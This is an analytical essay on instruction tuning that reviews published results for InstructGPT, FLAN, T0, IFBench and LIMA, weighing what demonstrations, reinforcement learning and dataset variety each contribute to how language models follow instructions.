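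The figures people usually quote for InstructGPT measure the final model, not the effect of the demonstrations alone. At the largest size, labellers preferred its responses to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a crafted prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the responses of the final model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues plot GPT-3's win rate against the SFT model without giving the number, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The final model won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, or odds of 2.76 to 1, and beat GPT-3 at odds of 5.67 to 1. If labellers' preferences were consistent enough for odds to multiply, the SFT model would beat GPT-3 at odds of 5.67 / 2.76, or 2.05 to 1, which is about 67% of the time.

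That estimate is probably too low. The same calculation gives the SFT model a win rate of only 47% against GPT-3 with the crafted text, yet labellers ranked the SFT model higher. Preferences between texts evidently don't follow a single scale here. Demonstrations produced a clear improvement and reinforcement learning produced another, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine precisely how much each contributed.

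### Invented content

The difference between the two kinds of training is plainest in the rate of invented content. Labellers checked closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, for information that was not in the prompt. In the paper, the final model invented something in 21% of responses and GPT-3 in 41%. A chart in the blog post from OpenAI also gives the SFT model's figure:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | Final model |
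|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Responses appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The chart's figure for the final model, 17.2%, is lower than the paper's 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. With either figure, the SFT model made up information least often. The demonstrations account for the whole improvement over GPT-3, and the later training reversed part of it. Quoting 21% against 41% as a benefit of human feedback in general therefore understates the effect of the demonstrations and leaves out the later reversal.

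Response length may explain some of this. The SFT model learned from mostly very short solutions, and a short response has less room for invention. Suppose a model writes one sentence per response and invents something in 7.8% of its sentences. If it wrote three sentences, each with the same chance of error, 21.6% of its responses would contain an invention, which is about the final model's rate. GPT-3, which had no training in when to stop, may have added material after finishing the task. If so, much of what the demonstrations contributed here was teaching the model to stop. That helps a user who wants a summary, but it is different from learning to be accurate. Comparing responses of equal length would separate the two effects.

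Whether a response was appropriate for a customer assistant is a looser judgement. The demonstrations raised the share of responses judged appropriate from 81.1% to 88.0%, about three quarters of the total gain.

The demonstrations had mixed effects on standard academic tests. Without examples in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) fell from 78.1% to 75.3%. On 104 questions about what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 74.0% to 65.4%, a difference of nine questions. Its score on conversational questions about a passage (QuAC) rose from 42.6 to 45.2. These changes are small compared with the change in how often labellers preferred the model's answers.

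### Truthful answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so the benchmark counts how many answers are truthful and how many are both truthful and informative.

In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, however, which relies on human ratings, they call the improvement "small but significant" and report that the smallest final model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. They changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the introduction to the published version.

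The appendix helps explain the discrepancy. It gives an automatic grader's scores for the largest models with three kinds of text before the question: a set of sample questions and answers, an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and a combination of the two.

| Text before the question | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
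| Sample answers | Truthful | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Sample answers | Truthful and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Instruction | Truthful | 57.0% | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| Instruction | Truthful and informative | 22.6% | 25.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | Truthful | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| Both | Truthful and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

The final model's rate of truthful and informative answers is 2.7 times GPT-3's in the first setting, 2.2 times in the second and 1.3 times in the third, so "twice" is a fair summary of the automatic scores. But Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller claim is better supported because the human ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores.

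In every setting, the SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations, gave truthful and informative answers about as often as GPT-3 did. It more often gave answers that were truthful but uninformative. The share of such answers rose from 3% for GPT-3 to 24% for the SFT model when the prompt included sample answers, and from 20% to 65% when it also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" in cases of doubt. The SFT model may simply have followed that instruction better. Following instructions better does reduce falsehoods, but a user who asks about coughing and heart attacks still doesn't get the information they wanted.

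The drop from 22.4% for GPT-3 to 20.6% for the SFT model in the blog post's TruthfulQA scores is not evidence that demonstrations made GPT-3 less truthful, because the three scores in that row may not come from the same setting. The SFT score is identical to the largest SFT model's score with both texts, but the other two don't match any score in the table above. OpenAI describes the results as combined across model sizes.

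### A million examples of the wrong kind

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether other demonstrations would have worked as well. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large datasets that researchers built by adding written instructions to public language-processing tasks. Each run used about a million examples, which was nearly all of FLAN but only about 1% of T0. As with the SFT model, they chose the version of each model that the reward model scored highest. Both chosen versions had been trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of InstructGPT demonstrations. The FLAN model's reward score had stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

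Labellers preferred the FLAN model's responses to the SFT model's in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. In the introduction, Ouyang and colleagues describe this as performing "slightly worse", which understates a loss in about seven comparisons out of ten. On these customers' requests, fine-tuning on a million academic examples made both models better than plain GPT-3, but only about as good as GPT-3 with the crafted text.

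The final model beat FLAN 78% of the time and T0 79% of the time, but those win rates reflect both the choice of demonstrations and the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing the SFT model with FLAN and T0 avoids this problem. It also confirms that multiplying odds underrates the SFT model, since that method would have predicted win rates of only 56% against FLAN and 58% against T0.

Ouyang and colleagues point to two limitations of public datasets. First, these datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is difficult to make public datasets as varied as the inputs that real users type.

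Both explanations are plausible, but the first fits the final model better than the SFT model. Those percentages describe the reward model's prompts, and most of the demonstrations also had short solutions. If the SFT model did better at stories and brainstorming, it was probably not because they made up most of its demonstrations. The variety of the demonstrations seems a stronger explanation, since the labellers were told to invent diverse tasks and some prompts came from customers.

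The SFT model may also have learned the judges' style. The labellers who compared the responses belonged to the team that wrote the solutions it was trained on, and that team had written none of FLAN or T0. Fine-tuning on FLAN or T0 could have taught a model to follow instructions in a style these judges disliked. Ruling this out would have required a dataset with the same tasks but different writers.

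### Who judged, and on whose prompts

The same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked responses for the reward model and judged the results. They worked from the researchers' written instructions and asked them questions in a shared chat room. Under those instructions, they put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even so, a model that had learned the team's preferences would have had an advantage over GPT-3.

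To check whether the results depended on the labellers who produced the training data, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of it. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. The researchers also split the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%.

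These checks make it unlikely that the models had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but they are a weaker test for tastes that all the labellers shared. The held-out group came from the same two vendors, though without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original team did. None of the judges were the customers who wrote the prompts, so they could only infer what each customer wanted.

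The choice of prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written the test prompts for an early supervised version of it, so they mostly phrased them as instructions. An illustrative prompt for plain GPT-3 instead starts a list of boys' names with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line blank, which suits a model that continues text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the final models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is a stronger check than the held-out labellers because InstructGPT still did better on the kind of prompt that GPT-3 handles best.

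The customers were also not typical users, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. At least 96% of the data was in English. The ranking of the models is therefore well supported for English requests from OpenAI's early customers, and less certain for other languages and users.

### Requests unlike the training data

The paper also gives some evidence that InstructGPT could follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. Given the French prompt about the frog, it wrote a story about a lost, exhausted frog looking for a time machine. It also explained the purpose of the list in the code, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this behaviour, and they note that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

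These samples come from the final model, and the paper includes none from the SFT model for comparison. Some of the final model's faults may also come from the later training. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers tended to reward cautious answers and that the reward model learned this preference. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories of the benefits. The researchers attribute this reply instead to the training prompts, few of which contained a false assumption, so the model's ability to follow instructions did not extend to questioning this one.

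## Why training on some tasks helps with others

InstructGPT seemed to follow some kinds of instruction that were rare in its training data, but the evidence was a handful of samples. To measure such transfer, researchers have to leave whole kinds of task out of an instruction dataset and then test the model on them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google ran this experiment in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), before OpenAI published InstructGPT. They called their model FLAN, and its training data is one of the two academic datasets that later performed worse than InstructGPT's demonstrations.

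### Leaving out a whole kind of task

Wei and colleagues started with LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, and 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrase its examples as instructions. For example, a pair of sentences from a translation dataset becomes a request to translate the English sentence into French, with the French sentence as the solution. Some templates reverse the task, such as by asking for a film review that expresses a given sentiment.

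The researchers sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without that cluster's data. Before testing a model on natural language inference, for example, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every inference dataset from the training data. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar. Some earlier work had used a looser standard, counting a task as new whenever the model had not trained on that particular dataset.

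At test time, FLAN received an instruction and no solved examples. With the instruction wording that worked best on separate development data, it beat GPT-3, which also received no solved examples, on 20 of 25 datasets. But FLAN was built on LaMDA-PT, so comparing it with that model better isolates the effect of the demonstrations. The scores below come from Wei and colleagues, and FLAN's are averages over several instruction wordings.

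| Held-out task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 3 to 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| English to French translation (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Turning data into sentences (WebNLG, ROUGE-1) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |
| Natural language inference (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

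BLEU and ROUGE measure how far a text overlaps with a reference text, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

On the first three tasks, a few solved examples in the prompt bring the base model, LaMDA-PT, to about FLAN's level, so it could already judge reviews and translate. Training on other tasks mostly improved FLAN's ability to identify what to do from an instruction alone. On WebNLG, the examples helped more than FLAN's training did, perhaps because they show the expected wording, which a one-sentence instruction can't.

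Natural language inference is the exception. Examples in the prompt did not help LaMDA-PT on this task, but FLAN scored about 8 points higher on a test where guessing scores 33%. Training on other tasks therefore seems to have added something that examples could not bring out.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to continuing a text, because a base model does this throughout pretraining and needs no instruction for it. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which involve finishing a sentence or paragraph. On ReCoRD, which has a similar form, FLAN scored 67.8% and GPT-3 scored 90.2%.

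Some of the test material had appeared in LaMDA-PT's pretraining text, but the researchers found no sign that FLAN did better on datasets with more overlap. A more important limit is that the held-out tasks were academic exercises, like the training tasks. Transfer between such tasks did not extend fully to the requests of OpenAI's customers.

### More tasks and larger models

In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters together and added seven others to the training data one at a time. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment classification, and was still rising at the seventh. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. The researchers had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one, and were surprised that the number hardly mattered. Evidently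 a model gains more from new tasks than from new wordings of the same task.

T0, a model from the same year, had a similar design, with 39 training tasks and 11 test tasks. It also improved on tasks outside its training data. Chung and colleagues then raised the number of tasks to 1,836 in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) and found that most of the improvement came from the first 282.

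Wei and colleagues repeated the training on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on held-out tasks, but the three smallest unexpectedly got worse. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' entire capacity, while the large models still had room to learn how to follow instructions in general.

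That explanation fits their results, but it doesn't hold in general. T0 had only 11 billion parameters. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks, and its scores on 119 new tasks rose steeply. If 40 tasks use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 756 should have been far too many for one less than a tenth of that size.

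The difference may come from what the untuned models got wrong. Before training, the T5 model gave a permitted label in only 27% of its answers to classification tasks, so it could improve a great deal just by learning the right form. Full-size LaMDA-PT scored around 50% or better on most two-way choices, which suggests that it lost much less accuracy to badly formed answers. If the same was true of the smaller versions, they had little to gain from practice in form, and training could still weaken their other abilities.

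### How much of the instruction the model uses

One explanation for these results is that the model learns from each demonstration how the words of an instruction determine the answer, then applies what it has learned to new instructions. If so, corrupting the instructions in the training data should make the model perform considerably worse.

Wei and colleagues tested this by training one version of FLAN on inputs and solutions alone, so that a French translation followed an English sentence without any request. They trained another version with the name of the task and dataset in place of the instruction. When they tested the models with ordinary instructions on four held-out clusters, the version trained on inputs and solutions alone averaged 37.3, the version trained with names averaged 46.6, and FLAN itself averaged 55.2.

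LaMDA-PT's scores on the same datasets average about 38.5, calculated from the results for each dataset, although its prompts were designed for GPT-3. Compared with that average, training on other tasks without instructions brought no improvement, and training with labels brought about half of FLAN's improvement. Some of the shortfall could come from a mismatch, because both versions were tested with full instructions after training without them. But the version trained with labels did no better when the test used labels too, averaging 47.0.

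This looks like good support for the targeted account, but Kung and Peng reached a much more sceptical conclusion from two experiments. They used NatInst-V2, a dataset that gives each task a written definition and some solved examples. In the first experiment, they cut the definition of each classification task down to a list of the permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks, both in training and in testing. These models did almost as well on new tasks as models given the full definitions, whether they had trained on 10 cases per task or 800.

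In the second experiment, each training prompt kept its definition, but its solved example had a wrong answer of the right form. The solutions that the models learned to give were still correct. When tested on prompts with correct examples, models trained this way on up to 50 cases per task did almost as well as models whose training prompts had correct examples, and only a slight gap appeared at 200 cases. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered the scores of both, so the models did use the examples when they answered.

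After training on one example per task, the T5 model gave permitted labels 97% of the time, and its accuracy on new classification tasks rose from 12.8% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would score 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so it had learned more than the format, but not much more.

Formatting errors can also hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34% on these classification tasks, worse than guessing, because more than a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 scored 51.3% and the T5 model, which had been ahead, scored 47.1%.

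LLaMA with 7 billion parameters gave similar results to the T5 model. Its accuracy on classification tasks rose from 4.4% without training to 59.2% after training with full definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones. The simplified definitions therefore produced 95% of the gain from full ones on classification tasks, and 91% on tasks with free-text answers.

The results show that training still works when one description of a task is missing or misleading and another remains, a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. In the experiments on definitions, every prompt also contained solved examples (two for T5, one for LLaMA), and these reveal most of what a definition would add. In the experiment on wrong examples, the prompts still included the definition. Because no experiment removed both, the results don't show that the models ignored their instructions.

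The dataset may also have made the definitions easy to ignore. NatInst-V2 has one definition per task, repeated in every training case, so the input and the examples are usually enough to identify the task. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 different instructions, relied more on definitions. When Kung and Peng simplified them at test time, its score on free-text tasks dropped from 44.4 to 34.8. Its accuracy on classification tasks dropped by only 3.4 points, presumably because the list of labels mostly reveals what the task is.

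In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) garbled the instructions in 122,806 demonstrations combined from three datasets. They used six kinds of damage in equal shares. One kind removes small words such as "the", so a request to translate a sentence into French becomes "Translate sentence French". The others shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell about a quarter of the words. The researchers left the solutions and the text that the instructions refer to unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on versions of the dataset in which none, some or all of the instructions were damaged.

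Even damaging every training instruction did no visible harm to the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. It scored 66.0% on MMLU, compared with 65.8% after training on intact instructions. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 66.2%, compared with 63.0%.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on damaged instructions also helped when the test questions were damaged. With every question in Big-Bench Hard damaged, the model scored 50.6% after ordinary instruction tuning and 53.8% after training only on damaged instructions. The base model scored 54.9% on the same questions, so training on damaged instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost through ordinary instruction tuning.

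The study is a weak test of the targeted account because its benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, where the prompt includes five solved examples, both of these base models scored exactly the same before fine-tuning and after training on intact instructions. If demonstrations make no difference to a score, damaging them can't show which part of a demonstration matters. A person could also still understand most of the garbled instructions. Alajrami and colleagues do establish that training instructions needn't be grammatical or neatly worded, which is reassuring for anyone who collects them from real users.

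### Training without prompts, or on a single task

Even a garbled instruction partly identifies the task. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu, Manning and Liang fine-tuned base models on the solutions from the LIMA dataset and left every prompt blank. This training can teach a model what good answers look like in general, but not which answer belongs to which request.

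They also trained models on five narrow tasks, keeping the prompts and using 374 to 1,000 examples per task. They then compared each model with one trained from the same base on LIMA's complete demonstrations. A language model judged the two models' responses to a broad set of requests, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
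|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA solutions without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained without prompts came close to the performance of models with full instruction tuning. Prompt information contained in the solutions probably explains little of this result. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's solutions begin by restating the question, and when the researchers removed most of these restatements, OLMo's win rate barely changed, at 43.3%.

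A further test suggests why prompts mattered so little. Given a request, the Llama-2 base model assigned the proper answer a higher probability than a good answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model could therefore already match answers to requests about as well as the tuned one. But it gave other kinds of text, such as further requests, a higher probability than any answer, so making answers in general more probable was enough to get it to produce the right ones.

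The single-task models are harder to reconcile with the targeted account. A dataset of poems connects prompts with solutions, but it doesn't show a model how to explain or advise. Yet when the researchers asked how US states got their names, models trained only on programs, mathematics, poems or recipes all attempted an explanation, though one wrongly traced Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent. The mathematics model ended many unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions do, but it adopted their full style only when a request resembled a mathematics problem.

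The chess model almost always responded with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is partly because the opening moves are so predictable. In the toy model of a shared logit, a list of moves would barely raise that logit, because it looks no more like an answer than like any other page.

The single-task models, except the one trained on chess, won between 10% and 30% of their comparisons, still far short of full instruction tuning. The mathematics version of Llama-2 lost about three comparisons in four to a model trained on only about a thousand demonstrations. The method also slightly favoured transfer, because Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of training epochs for each narrow dataset that gave the best responses to general requests. A developer who wanted a poetry model would choose the number that gave the best poems, and might end up with a model that transfers less.

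Three hand-written rules that adjusted the base model's probabilities as it generated text achieved a similar win rate without any training. The first made the end of the response steadily more probable, the second penalised tokens that the response already contained, and the third raised or lowered the probability of 15 fixed tokens by constant amounts. With these rules, Llama-2 won 24.4% of its comparisons. Removing the first rule reduced this to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others. This suggests that a good part of what demonstrations teach may simply be when to end a response.

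These results seem to contradict the experiment in which FLAN gained nothing from training without instructions. The likely reason is that the solutions differ. LIMA's are full answers to varied questions, so their form alone distinguishes them from other web text. Many of FLAN's are a single label or a short phrase, and a reader can't tell from the word "yes" which task it completes. The tests also differ. A judge of general requests can reward any relevant and readable answer, but a fluent response to the wrong task earns no credit on FLAN's benchmarks.

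The targeted account is therefore too strong as an explanation of the basic habit of answering, which nearly any set of answer-like texts can bring out. It better explains cases where the user wants one particular operation on a text and the prompt contains no examples, as in FLAN's tests. In practice, developers can't easily confine the effect of fine-tuning to one task. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a base model to a single job to test its safety as if it were a general chatbot, because it may well behave like one.

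### Constraints the model has not met

A general request can have many acceptable answers, but a constraint such as a word limit is either met or broken. The IFEval benchmark measures how well models follow 25 types of such constraints. Many developers generate training data specifically to improve at this, and Nvidia's data for Nemotron-4 340B used constraints from IFEval's list.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether such practice carries over to 58 new types of constraint. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The researchers attached the constraints to 300 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each combination made sense. A short program checks whether a response complies.

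Researchers scored Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. They also gave the preference-trained version extra reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each constraint it satisfied.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 28.9 |
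| Preference-trained model with extra training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model satisfied most of IFEval's constraints but only about a fifth of the new ones in IFBench. Much larger models also had trouble with IFBench in mid-2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still reports results on the two tests separately and describes IFBench as the more challenging.

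Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. They are probably right, but the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores exaggerates the overfitting. The researchers deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. For example, writing two statements for every question would be hard even for a model that had never trained on an IFEval constraint. A cleaner test keeps the benchmark the same and changes the training data.

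Some of their other experiments do this, although they use reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. In one, the researchers removed a whole category of constraint from training and then tested the model on IFEval. Removing constraints on upper and lower case or on format made almost no difference, while removing those on length or keywords did the most harm. The model may have had less to learn about case and format, since it already scored 83% and 94% on them before the extra training, compared with 69% on length and 79% on keywords. The small effect of removing those two categories is therefore not clear evidence of transfer.

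Another experiment changed only the numbers in the constraints between training and testing. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models tested on a new range consistently scored lower than models trained on that range, so even a familiar constraint did not transfer completely to new values. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

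Variety helped here, as it did with FLAN's clusters. Training on more types of constraint improved results on IFBench, while the number of types taken from IFEval mattered much less. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though neither benchmark combines more than three.

Better demonstrations might achieve some of this, but they are hard to produce. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, respond to prompts with up to five constraints. The best model satisfied every constraint in 26% of its responses, and the worst in 6%. A program can pick out the successes, but a developer building a dataset this way has to discard most of the responses.

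Training for precision can also make models less helpful. The extra reinforcement learning lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which rates general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of asking for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models with the extra training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward based on preferences, so that models are not rewarded only for satisfying the constraint.

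## LIMA and how few examples are enough

Hewitt and colleagues compared their models with one trained on the full LIMA dataset, which has only 1,000 demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues built that dataset in 2023 to find out how little fine-tuning a strong base model needs. Their experiment supports the conclusion that about a thousand good demonstrations can give a base model the manner of a helpful assistant. This is narrower than their own conclusion that a model learns almost everything in pretraining.

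### Where the demonstrations came from

The researchers took 750 demonstrations from websites and 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

| Source | Demonstrations | Average solution, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, creative writing | 150 | 274 |
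| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

LIMA takes high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and pairs each with its top answer if that answer scored at least 10. It excludes answers that are shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, use the first person, or refer to other answers. It also uses articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, with the title as the prompt and the text as the solution. Popular posts on Reddit are often jokes, so LIMA uses stories and poems selected by hand from the site. The solutions written for LIMA keep a uniform tone and often acknowledge the question before answering it. Thirteen of LIMA's prompts are harmful or toxic requests, paired with full or partial refusals.

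The dataset has few demonstrations, but they are long. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 685,000 tokens of solutions, more than half of them from wikiHow. InstructGPT had about 13 times as many demonstrations, but their solutions total only about 620,000 tokens. LIMA's training run cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, so the model saw somewhat less than the full amount, but the two datasets are still similar in size. The figure of 1,000 also doesn't include the work of the Stack Exchange users who wrote and voted on the answers from which the researchers picked 400.

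### How people rated the responses

The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these demonstrations, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting model, also called LIMA, on 300 new prompts, including 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. The two groups had been in contact beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this led to some similarities between the training and test prompts.

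For each prompt, crowd workers saw one response from LIMA and one from another model, and either picked the better response or marked neither as significantly better. One of the other models was a version of Alpaca built on the same LLaMA model as LIMA. The rest were commercial models as they stood in April 2023, including DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *MetaAI*, a critical 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, includes the full split of the results.

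| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's abstract adds the first two columns together, reporting LIMA's responses as equal or preferred in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003. These figures are correct, but LIMA lost to GPT-4 about three times as often as it won, and the 43% is easy to misread as near parity.

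Alpaca is the most useful comparison because it had the same base model as LIMA and only supervised training. LIMA won twice as often as it lost, although Alpaca had 52 times as many demonstrations. The other four models started from different base models, so their results mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, could be due to chance, although Zhou and colleagues find it striking. If each prompt received one judgement, LIMA won 132 comparisons and lost 105. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

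Preference tests only rank models against each other, so the researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's responses against what the prompts required. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failures. The training data included a demonstration in a related format for 43 of the 50 prompts, so the researchers added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other 7. They rated 9 of those 20 responses as excellent, 7 as acceptable and 4 as failures. One unfamiliar prompt was a request for a comedy routine about an electricity company in the style of George Carlin. Another was a request to order a pizza, and LIMA responded with a placeholder for a link and an explanation that it couldn't place the order itself.

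The audit suggests that LIMA did more than copy the formats it was trained on, which fits the evidence on transfer from FLAN and the single-task models. But the researchers graded their own model, and 20 responses are too few to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 12% one.

### Thirty dialogues and six formats

Each of the 1,000 demonstrations had only one turn. In ten live conversations, LIMA referred sensibly to earlier turns, but in six of those conversations it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again. They wrote 10 of the dialogues and adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads.

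With the added dialogues, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The researchers judged the new version significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and equal in the other three.

A still smaller addition, of six demonstrations, improved formatting. A version of LIMA trained on 994 demonstrations often ignored requests for a particular structure. When asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote a plan with different parts. The researchers then added six demonstrations with set structures, such as a product page with three named sections. The new version followed the coffee shop prompt exactly, although no demonstration contained a marketing plan. The researchers tried only a few such prompts and printed two of them, so the evidence is largely anecdotal.

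Pretraining had probably already taught the model how people refer back to earlier remarks, and the 30 dialogues made it do so by default. They seem too few to have taught it to hold a conversation from scratch. In the toy model, this tendency would be a second logit, which a few examples could move a long way. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because there were only ten conversations and one bad turn can spoil those that follow.

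### Quality, variety and quantity

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several datasets to find out which properties of a dataset matter most. They sampled five responses to every test prompt and had ChatGPT grade each response for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test quality, the researchers trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher. To test variety, they compared the filtered answers with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all respond to "how to" questions. The more varied Stack Exchange data gave significantly better results. To test quantity, they trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, but up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement.

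The first two comparisons each changed more than one thing. The quality filter removed short answers and answers written in the first person as well as those with low scores, so the remaining answers were also longer on average and closer in style to an assistant's. WikiHow articles differ from Stack Exchange answers in length and layout as well as in the variety of their prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that other differences between the sites may have affected the comparison.

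The grading instructions affect all three results. They reserve the top grade for responses that are easy to read because of headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and they have no criterion for whether a response is true. Grades on this scale are good at showing whether a model writes like an assistant. Once it does, more demonstrations from the same source can improve only the content of its answers, which this test was poorly suited to measure. The lack of improvement from adding examples is therefore good evidence that a model needs few examples to learn an assistant's style, but weak evidence about accuracy or skill.

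### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues interpret these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. They reason that if this is right, a rather small set of demonstrations should be enough for this later training.

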